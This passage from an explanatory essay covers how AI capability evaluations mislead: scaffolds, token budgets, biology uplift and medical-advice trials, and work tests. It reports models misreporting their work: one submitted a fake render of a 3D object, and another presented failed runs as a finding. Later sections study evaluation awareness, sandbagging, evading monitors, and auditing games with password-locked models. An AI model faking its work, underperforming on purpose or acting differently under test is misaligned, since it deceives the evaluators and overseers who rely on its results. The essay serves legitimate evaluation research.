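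More tools don't always help either. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a test by the software company Vercel in which the success rate rose from 80% to 100% after Vercel cut the number of tools from 15 to two. The paper also cites independent monitoring in which the scaffold alone changed scores by up to 11 to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) puts the advantage of developers' own scaffolds at only 2 to 4 points for recent Claude and Gemini models, whereas replacing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4 in a similar scaffold raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. A better model can therefore matter more than a better scaffold, but a few points are often enough to reverse the order of two close competitors.

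Changing the scaffold alters rankings more on some benchmarks than on others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* gives an agreement score of 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, although the second estimate is very uncertain. An agent can also solve different tasks under a new scaffold while its average score stays the same. At worst, a new scaffold changes the task itself, as happened with the one that lost the answer options.

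Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that changing the scaffold moved a model's success rate by at most eight points but changed the number of tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. When the token budget is tight, an agent with a wasteful scaffold may therefore run out of tokens on tasks it could have solved with a larger budget, and these failures look like a lack of ability.

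### More ability or more guesses

A score that rises with the budget doesn't prove that the model is using the extra tokens well, because even random guessing succeeds more often with more attempts. METR (2026) cites AlphaCode, an older program-writing system from Google DeepMind, which solved almost no problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

Testers can compare one long attempt with several independent shorter attempts that use the same total number of tokens. If one agent produces a single solution and an identical agent produces ten independent ones, each of the 11 solutions is equally likely to be the best, so the second agent should have the best one 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. If a long attempt with ten times the token budget beats a short attempt less often than that, starting over ten times and keeping the best result would have worked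 better.

*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared continuing a run with starting afresh for four agents on four benchmarks, with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All the agents kept finding better solutions as they continued, but their gains eventually slowed and fell below those from fresh starts.

Starting again helps only if someone can tell which solution is best. On HealthBench, ten short attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%, but a patient given ten different pieces of advice doesn't know which to follow. McFadyen and colleagues also gave credit if any of up to 999 submissions in an attempt was correct. When they counted only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, because models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates didn't drop on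 SWE-Bench Pro, because models generally kept their correct solutions.

A late success is better evidence of ability when guessing could not have produced it. Finding the hidden string in one of AISI's hacking exercises usually requires several steps that build on one another. If an agent finds it after 40 million tokens without cheating, the larger budget has revealed something the model can do. The evidence is stronger if the agent succeeds again from a fresh start. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two of five attempts. By that standard, newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark in the analysis, so their gains did not come only from single lucky runs.

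For misuse, however, luck may be enough, unless the failed attempts alert the defenders. At $10 an attempt, an attack that works once in 50 tries costs about $500 per success on average.

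## High test scores and weaker results in practice

With a bigger budget or a better scaffold, a model can often do more than its first score suggested. But models that do well on a test can also disappoint the people who use them, much as the Delhi schoolchildren solved nearly all of the problems about imaginary sales and then struggled in the pretend market.

Tests often leave out parts of the job. A biology benchmark gives the model an expert-written question that contains the relevant facts. Someone working in a laboratory has to notice a problem, describe it to the model, judge the answer and then do the work by hand.

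When a model performs worse in practice than on a test, it may lack an ability the test didn't require. Its users may also fail to get useful answers from it, or fail to use the ones they get. Or the test may have graded something other than what the customer wanted. The cause matters because a more knowledgeable model won't necessarily help people who ask it the wrong question.

### Biology questions on a screen

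Governments and developers worry that models could help untrained people do dangerous biology. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) measured uplift on eight sets of biology problems that people could solve at a computer.

Ten novices without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, switching between working with and without models. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer tasks, and the researchers randomly decided who could use models. Those with access could choose from several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet but not AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

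After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated that models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, where the odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p). An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of

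0.219 / (1 + 0.219) = 18%.

The ratio of the two accuracies is closer to 3.4. That is still a large effect.

On a test of practical virology problems, novices scored 5.1% without AI models and 27.7% with them, while experts with internet access but no models scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that both groups took. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices if they took longer.

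Models did not help on one benchmark, Long-Form Virology, where novices scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everybody the scientific paper that contained the key information, and they suspect that this made the task mostly about reading instead of searching. The result is also less reliable than the others, because the researchers accidentally left a section out of the participants' instructions. Still, it makes sense that uplift depends on what people have without the model, since a model that is good at finding the right paper adds little for someone who already has it.

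The researchers also gave the problems to the models without a person.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best model) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |

On the molecular biology test, novices who could choose among models scored about half as much as the best model did on its own. This is partly because the novices had to guess which model was best, which the researchers knew only afterwards. Novices also lost marks by overruling good answers. Most (83.1%) tried to check what the models told them, about half were unsure what to do when models disagreed, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

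I wouldn't judge people too harshly for checking the model's answers. Deferring to the model works well on questions it usually gets right, but a novice can't tell which ones those are. Participants with models were right only about 45% of the time even when they said they were 100% confident.

Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark in the table where people clearly improved the results. However, a few participants found some of its questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. Some of the advantage may have come from web searches.

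### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether the same sort of help works for hands-on biology. Between June and August 2025, they ran a randomized trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Half had studied a biological science.

The researchers randomly gave 77 of the 153 participants access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. They were taught only safety and, beforehand, how to use language models. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) made up the core workflow. The staff who assessed the results did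 not know which group each sample came from.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| The same, among regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Models made no detectable difference on the main outcome, but this result is very imprecise because there were only nine successes in total. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

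Other results showed signs of a modest benefit. People with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner than people without them, and the difference in success rates on that task was statistically significant among regular attenders, though not in the whole group. Hong and colleagues also broke four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of the steps, a larger share of the people with models completed the step. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already got through the earlier ones.

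The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the estimate is useful but should carry less weight than the main result, which they had specified in advance.

The main result was imprecise because the tasks proved much harder than anyone expected and few people completed the workflow. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete it, while experts and skilled forecasters expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had low statistical power, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect. If models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting the effect, rising to 73% if they had tripled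 the odds.

The trial is still informative about very large effects. If models had multiplied success in the laboratory by 3.4, as they did on screen, about 22% of the model group, or 17 people, should have completed the workflow. Only four did, and 3.4 lies outside the confidence interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two studies.

### What changed between the screen and the bench

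The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, because o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 were available in both studies. Refusals don't explain it either. Hong and colleagues used models with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and in the on-screen study 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

One obvious difference between the tests and laboratory work is manual skill. A person can know exactly what to do and still do it badly, and movements are hard for a beginner to learn from text, however much the model knows about biology. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

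The novices in the laboratory also had to come up with their own questions. An expert had written the on-screen problem in the right technical terms, so a novice could pass it straight to a model. In the laboratory, participants had a goal and an inventory, and had to work out what they didn't understand. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know which follow-up question to ask and may not recognise an incomplete answer. As many as 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although the work involved judging by eye.

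The heaviest users did not do best at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. This is only weak evidence that more use of the same kind would not have helped, because people who are stuck have more reason to ask for help.

The novices failed at the DNA task partly because the models also made mistakes. The models guided people fairly well through growing cells, but often gave wrong answers about what was needed for the DNA task. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

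The chat logs could help separate the models' errors from the novices'. A researcher could have an expert rewrite the novices' questions, then give both versions to the same model. If the model answered the rewritten questions correctly, it had the knowledge but the novices failed to draw it out; if not, it lacked the ability. Hong and colleagues do not determine how much each explanation contributes.

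Time also matters, because solving an on-screen problem took hours, while a laboratory task could take days and one mistake could mean starting again. Participants could start some tasks only later in the eight weeks, or only after succeeding at an earlier one. A longer trial might have turned more partial progress into finished work, or the internet group might have caught up. Some participants in the on-screen study also had experience testing language models and writing prompts, whereas the laboratory participants got four hours of general training.

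Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models became less convinced that the models helped them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

The trial compared what beginners did with the models to what similar beginners did with the internet, so it did not measure what the models can do in biology. The models could not do the physical work themselves, and the trial included no experienced biologists, who might have got more out of them. Hong and colleagues therefore warn that their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate, which developers often want when they use uplift studies to make decisions about risk.

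The trial is also old for this field. GPT-5 reached the participants about two weeks before the end, and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final week. Later models may make fewer mistakes on the DNA task, and people have had another year to get used to AI models. The trial therefore does not show how well novices would do with the models of late 2026. Its more lasting finding is that the odds of answering a question correctly can improve fourfold with little or no visible improvement in finished laboratory work.

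### Medical advice for the public

The gap between test scores and practical results also appears in medical advice, where the user needs only information and not the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized study in which models alone did far better than ordinary people who used them for medical advice.

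Manual skill cannot explain that gap. The models contained the knowledge, but much of it either did not reach the people or did not change their decisions.

A written medical case already contains a lot of expert judgment, because somebody has chosen which symptoms to mention and put them in a sensible order. A person with a bad headache may not think to mention a stiff neck, or may ask whether a particular painkiller is safe when they need to know whether to go to hospital. A model can answer that question well and still leave the person less informed than its results on written cases would suggest.

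It helps to write this as a chain. Leaving lucky guesses aside, the chance that a person with a model makes the right decision is

P(right decision) = P(person tells the model what matters) × P(model then answers correctly) × P(person then acts on the answer).

A test of the model alone measures only the middle term, because the tester has supplied the facts and a program or an expert reads the answer. Take some imaginary numbers. If people tell the model what matters 60% of the time, the model is then right 95% of the time, and people act on a correct answer 70% of the time, the result is

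0.60 × 0.95 × 0.70 = 40%.

A perfect model would raise this only to 42%. Getting people to tell the model what matters in 90% of cases would raise it to 60%. A developer who looks only at the benchmark would work on improving the model, where there is less to gain.

Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors too, and a good doctor asks about them. A model that answers without checking for an unmentioned symptom, such as a stiff neck, lacks part of medical skill, even if it would pass a written exam. Medical skill also includes explaining the answer clearly enough that a worried person acts on it. Whether the gap between test scores and practical results is due to the user or the model therefore depends on what the model is for. If the model is a tool for doctors, most of the gap comes from testing it with untrained users it was never meant to serve. In a public advice service, much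 of the gap is due to abilities the model lacks, and the developer should test for them with real people.

Testers could compare a model that waits for questions with the same model instructed to ask its own, keeping everything else the same. If people made better decisions with the second, the model could already draw out the facts but hadn't been doing so without the instruction. If the model asked useless questions, the weakness would be in the model, and more instruction for users would not address it.

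### Code that passes its tests

A model that scores well on programming tests can do worse in practice, even if nobody misuses it, because customers also care about qualities the tests don't measure. The automatic tests in most coding benchmarks check whether the program behaves correctly on certain inputs. They usually don't check whether another programmer could understand the code, whether it comes with documentation, or whether it fits the rest of the project.

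METR had an AI agent from early 2025 make changes to real open-source projects, ran the projects' tests, and then had people judge whether the changes were good enough to merge into the projects. Code that passed the tests often wasn't ready to merge. It might work but lack documentation or tests of its own, or be untidy enough that a maintainer would send it back.

Human review is closer to practice, but its results need a human baseline. Reviewers also reject plenty of human-written code, so a rejection doesn't prove that the agent fell below the human level. Suppose an agent passes the automatic tests on 60 of 100 tasks and reviewers accept 30 of its solutions. If the same reviewers, without knowing who wrote what, would accept 80 of 100 solutions by experienced programmers, the fair comparison is 30 with 80. The agent's acceptance rate is then 37.5% of the human rate, well below what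 its 60 passes suggest but somewhat better than the raw 30%.

When reviewers reject an agent's code, the model may lack an ability, or the instructions may have left out what reviewers look for. An agent told only to pass the tests has no reason to write documentation, for example. Evaluators can check by telling the agent the reviewers' criteria and having them review its work again. If the code is then acceptable, the original instructions were at fault. Otherwise, the agent can't yet do that part of the job, and the automatic tests didn't measure this.

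Human review is expensive, and testers would like another model to do it. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, tried this on the Remote Labor Index, which it developed with Scale AI. The index has 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, from architecture to animation, and the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work on each project with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

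According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report from July, Claude Fable 5 produced acceptable work on 16.1% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and GPT-5.5 on 6.3%. The best result eight months earlier was 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety also scored the new models with automatic judges it had tuned on older ones, and these overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold and Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. That would put both models at around 20%, above Fable 5's human-marked score. The judges still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

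The judges made mistakes because this work is hard to judge. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished object. A reviewer could discover this only by opening the model file and looking at the shape, so a judge that can't operate the software will miss it. Chandak and colleagues could mark answers much more easily because they had a stored answer to compare against, but a stored answer is little help when a client could accept many different designs.

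Fable 5's lead is partly due to its configuration. It had a budget of up to $150 per project, three times that of the other models, because its tokens cost more. It also completed only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls interrupted the test. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%, still well ahead of the other models.

A model can do well on exams and still produce work that a client would reject four-fifths of the time. I don't think the marking explains much of this gap. The human reviewers judged the work by what a paying customer would want, and the agents had 24 hours, a powerful processor and the tools to operate a computer. More elaborate scaffolds may well do better, as they have before, but most of these failures look like an inability to carry a long job through to a usable result.

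### Two tied models at work

In November 2026, Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks barely separated the two leading models. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came out a few days later and matched that score (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*).

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do and graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

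Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of testing in October, which had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and the design of research. Each model got roughly what a new employee would get, including a workspace and a Google account. It had one attempt and no help from people.

With the index scores beside the work scores, the two rounds look like this:

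| Model | Round | Index | Average work score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | October | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 174 | 82% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | about 174 | 65% |

Between the two versions of Astra, the index rose by about five points and the work score did not change. Between the two versions of Fable, the index rose by eight points and the work score by 17. If the tasks and grading were comparable in both rounds, the same kind of progress on benchmarks brought Fable much closer to doing the job but Astra no closer. With so few tasks, a couple of good or bad attempts could account for some of the difference, so I wouldn't assume that Fable 5.2 would lead by 17 points in another office.

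A work score of 65% also doesn't mean that the model can do 65% of the job. The score is the share of items on a checklist that the model's work satisfied, and Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that the models may have satisfied the easier ones. A piece of work with one serious error still goes back for revision. Suppose that a task has ten items and that a model satisfies each with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that it satisfies all ten is then:

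| Chance for each item | Chance for all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.65¹⁰ = 1% |
| 82% | 0.82¹⁰ = 14% |
| 95% | 0.95¹⁰ = 60% |

Real errors tend to cluster, so the true figures would differ. But the table shows that a model can improve a great deal on average while almost all of its work still needs correction, and that usable work may then appear rather suddenly.

No model met the standard on any task, partly because Epoch AI removes tasks that models have mastered. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. This approach is sensible for tracking what models still can't do, but it gives a poor estimate of how much of the organisation's work AI can do.

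Some of the gap between index scores and performance at work arises because benchmarks mostly contain tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models with particular benchmarks in mind, which Hong and her colleagues compare to teaching a pupil to the exam. In October, the models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on open-ended work. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it crammed in too much information, even though it could look at many examples of Epoch AI's style. Few readers would have liked the graphic, though an organisation with different taste might have marked it less severely.

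The test may also be harsher than ordinary office work, because the models had a single attempt, whereas a new employee can show a draft to a colleague and revise it after comments. Giving the models comments and a second attempt would show how much of the shortfall a little supervision could remove. That experiment would have to count the supervisor's time, since a manager who has to find every mistake may prefer to do the work alone.

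Comments alone may not fix the models' weaknesses in research. In November, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so they may not notice when their drafts aren't good enough. These are failures of judgment, not the result of a clumsy user or a rigid marking program. Benchmarks with stored answers rarely require such judgment, though it matters in research.

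In one example from October, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other AI models. It set the models' token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

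## Getting a model to show what it can do

GPT-6 Astra gave other models too few tokens and presented their failures as a finding, a mistake that human testers make too. Elicitation is the work of avoiding this mistake. Much of this work is tedious because testers have to read each failed attempt and decide whether it is evidence about the model.

### From baseline to final test

METR (2024) published example guidelines for doing this with agents, and the AI Security Institute has a checklist for its own teams. Combined, they suggest roughly this procedure:

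1. Set aside some tasks for a final test, and record the model's baseline score on the others with a simple set-up.
2. Read the failed attempts.
3. Repair trivial failures, such as a badly formatted command.
4. Try different prompts.
5. Add tools, a better scaffold and a larger budget.
6. Train the model on examples.
7. Run the best version on the tasks set aside at the start.

The order of the steps is flexible. METR wants the model to have a command line, room to reason and some training in following instructions before testers examine its failures, but testers also need a baseline to tell how much each change helped. The institute also asks its researchers to run a pilot study and to report what didn't work, so that colleagues don't repeat it.

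The hardest judgments come when testers read the failures. METR sorts them into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What to do in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent's software cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and run the task again, or count it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it after a serious attempt to solve the problem on the practice tasks |

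Telling the agent to hurry would fix the last example but might cause careless mistakes on other tasks, whereas a spurious failure has a fix that works on almost all tasks. An attentive person with no knowledge of the subject should also be able to spot a spurious failure, and the model should keep erring in the same direction. For example, METR would call the failure spurious if a model always assumes that tasks are easier than they are, but the problem is probably real if the model sometimes assumes they are harder.

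Suppose a tester has 100 hacking tasks and keeps 60 for the final test. At first, the agent solves 10 of the 40 practice tasks. The tester reads the 30 failures and finds six refusals, four badly formatted commands and two crashes. Once the tester fixes these problems, the agent solves eight of those 12 tasks, and better tools let it solve another four, bringing the total to 22 out of 40 (55%). It then solves 27 of the 60 final tasks (45%). The ten-point gap may mean that the tester tuned the set-up too closely to the practice tasks, but with so few tasks, it could easily be chance. Either way, the tester should report 45%.

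Counting a failure as a success can also make the model look too capable, as METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns. OpenAI counts refusals as successes when it tests for dangerous skills. The LessWrong post *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* quotes OpenAI as saying this gives "a conservative upper bound on performance", and argues that the few large jumps in Astra's results are probably artefacts of the adjustment. If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 35 wrong and refuses 25, its raw score is 40% and its adjusted score is 65%. On the questions it attempted, it scored 40/75, or 53%. The 65% is an upper bound only if the 35 wrong answers stay wrong, and a better scaffold might correct some of them.

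METR lists several signs that a test has gone wrong. If an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of ten on the same task, the instructions may be ambiguous or a program may be faulty. Failures on easy tasks suggest poor elicitation, and successes on very hard ones may be lucky guesses. If the score falls after researchers exclude or repeat some runs, METR treats this as evidence that somebody is gaming the test.

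These guidelines are sensible, but METR called them "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. More than two years later, NAAIMES still referred people who test agents to a related METR protocol, among other guides.

### Five to twenty times the training compute

The AI Security Institute's claim that elicitation can be worth a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute appears to come from a paper of December 2023. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that researchers had tested on different benchmarks. They converted each improvement into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain:

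gain = C′ / C

C is the compute developers used to train the model, and C′ is the compute they would have needed to reach the improved score without the technique.

Researchers taught Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training had used about 20 times as much compute. On those tests, learning to use tools therefore helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching it to use the tools took only about 0.1% as much compute as its original training.

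Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain of more than five, and some had a gain of more than 20. Training models to follow instructions had a gain of over 3,900 on tests of following instructions but none on many other language tests. Similarly, a calculator may improve a model's score on an arithmetic test as much as a great deal of extra training would, but not help it write an essay.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and say they don't have high confidence in each estimate. Their figures are also old. On many benchmarks, asking a model to think step by step improved results as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold, but many current models do this without being asked, so their baseline scores already include the benefit. Elicitation can still make a very large difference, as it did when Astra played unfamiliar games with OpenAI's software. But multiplying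 a 2026 model's training compute by five or twenty is not a sound way to estimate its hidden ability.

### Evaluation awareness

The researchers in Kolkata posed as shoppers partly because a child who knows about a test may behave differently. Language models can sometimes identify a test too. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote during a search task that part of its prompt may have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

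To measure how well newer models can do this, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. They asked 12 models whether each record came from a test, using up to five questions chosen to suit the model. A record's score was the share of answers that called it a test. The researchers then calculated

AUROC = P(a random test record scores higher than a random real one),

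with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. Even 0.89 means that Opus 4.6 would put about one pair in nine in the wrong order.

In a smaller comparison, six models also mistook real coding conversations for tests about half the time. Their answers depended on what they were asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the likely motive behind some software tasks from a benchmark, it almost always said they were practical work, but when asked where the same tasks came from, it usually said a test.

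Asking a model directly whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test when someone raises the subject, provided it answers honestly, but not whether it would notice unprompted. Researchers can avoid asking by training a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity, but a probe can pick up the wrong signal. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026), a standard probe labelled 94.5% of real requests as tests after the researchers rewrote them in a benchmark's layout. The figure fell to 7.2% when they retrained the probe on examples whose layout didn't reveal which were tests, so the original probe had mostly learned to recognise the benchmark layout.

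Testers mainly need to know whether a model's awareness of being tested changes what it does. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises conflicting evidence. In one study, strengthening or weakening this awareness changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing remarks about being tested in the written reasoning of open models had at most small effects on their answers.

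Some of this research uses models deliberately trained to behave differently when they are being tested. One team trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code during tests but not in real use, which gave researchers a known difference to try their methods on. Researchers can use such a model to check whether a method works, but not to estimate how often other models behave differently under test.

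Developers have also seen models become aware of being tested without being deliberately trained to. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later on. In a system card, the safety report released with a new model, Anthropic wrote that Claude Sonnet 5 did this significantly more than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), however, describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested too often. For the same reason, Anthropic decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail or murder (quoted in Willison, 2025).

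Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, not how well they solve problems. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, making the result look too reassuring. In a capability test, this awareness could raise or lower the score. Li and colleagues cite a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 exploited its knowledge that it was taking a web-search test. A model might also deliberately perform below its ability.

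### Built-in and unprompted sandbagging

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, would undermine the procedure, because the failures would look real and the tester would leave them alone. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that developers induce from sandbagging that a model initiates. Almost all experiments so far, including those in this paper, study the first kind. Researchers tell a model to do badly or train it to, then try to detect or undo the deception.

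Niyigaba and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which models deliberately underperformed, or "sandbagged", in contrived situations without being told to. This shows that models can sandbag on their own, but not that they do so in ordinary tests. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging.

How reassuring this is depends on how good the monitoring is. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could underperform on tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI found this in adversarial tests where it pushed the model to evade the monitors, and in most of them it instructed the model to do so. According to the news site Transformer, OpenAI's system card says of covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was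 already doing this on safety tasks it doesn't like. His job makes the worry worth taking seriously, but it is an opinion, and Transformer reports no test result that supports it.

Psychologists can catch people who fake a disability by giving them a test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who can't tell the answers apart should get about half right, so someone who gets only 30 out of 100 right almost certainly knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured particular positions in the list of options rather than avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks option B will score near chance, however much it knows, so this test would miss it.

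### The auditing game

To find out whether a method uncovers hidden ability, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues used password-locked models, which are trained to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can measure what the model does with the password, then see how much of that ability a tester can recover without it. *The Elicitation Game* later made the hidden ability harder to recover and compared prompting, further training and direct changes to the model's internal activity. METR suggests that testers try their own procedure on a password-locked model before relying on it.

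*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes the most realistic trial so far. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed. The three honest models included decoys with odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours to read responses, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

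The table gives the second team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperforms on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperforms on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The team got one model right in the first round and two in the second. The numbers may overstate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% to catch a sandbagger and at most 50% to clear an honest model. But the team was also badly wrong in its written verdict after the first round, when it was confident that Cedar was the only one of the five models that anyone should deploy.

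Prompting caused much of the trouble. The team tried solved examples and 16 other prompts, some of which, such as Bible verses, shouldn't have helped an honest model. Scores rose and fell unpredictably, and some honest models improved more than Cedar did. The team also suspected Yew because it did worse than they expected for its size, but Yew was a copy of the small, honest model they were using for comparison, with extra layers that did nothing.

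The team had much more success when it trained each suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. This raised Cedar's score on every kind of task higher than it had been with the password. The team ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking tasks, but Taylor and colleagues later did, and Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points. Training the models to stop refusing requests did not help.

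However, the honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained ten points on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, so the team continued to suspect it of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, and recommend that developers train models on examples of the test before measuring a dangerous skill.

This is good advice, but two sandbaggers made from the same Llama model are a small sample. A password lock may also be easier to break than underperformance that a model has reasons for, since such a model might adapt to the attempt. On the other hand, Cedar and Oak did not need to work out a plan as they went, and a model that does may leave traces of it in its written reasoning.

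### Revealing or teaching?

A model that improves after a single demonstration may have learned something new rather than revealed an ability it was hiding. In the same study, most of the models came close to a perfect score at tic-tac-toe after training on one winning game. Their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win every time by repeating the moves from that game.

The science questions are different, because one solved example can't contain the answers to the other 197. If a model improves on those, it must already have had most of the knowledge it needed. But the example may have taught it a habit, such as working through the options before choosing. Baobab's ten points could have come from learning such a habit, even though it had never hidden anything.

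Oak's improvement probably had more than one cause. The password restored only 13 points on the hacking tasks, so at least 22 of the 35 points came from something other than removing the lock. The lesson may have taught Oak something about hacking, or it may have improved on a poor prompt and would have helped the unlocked model just as much. The team also made the improvement look larger by testing the model at several stages of training and keeping the stage with the highest score.

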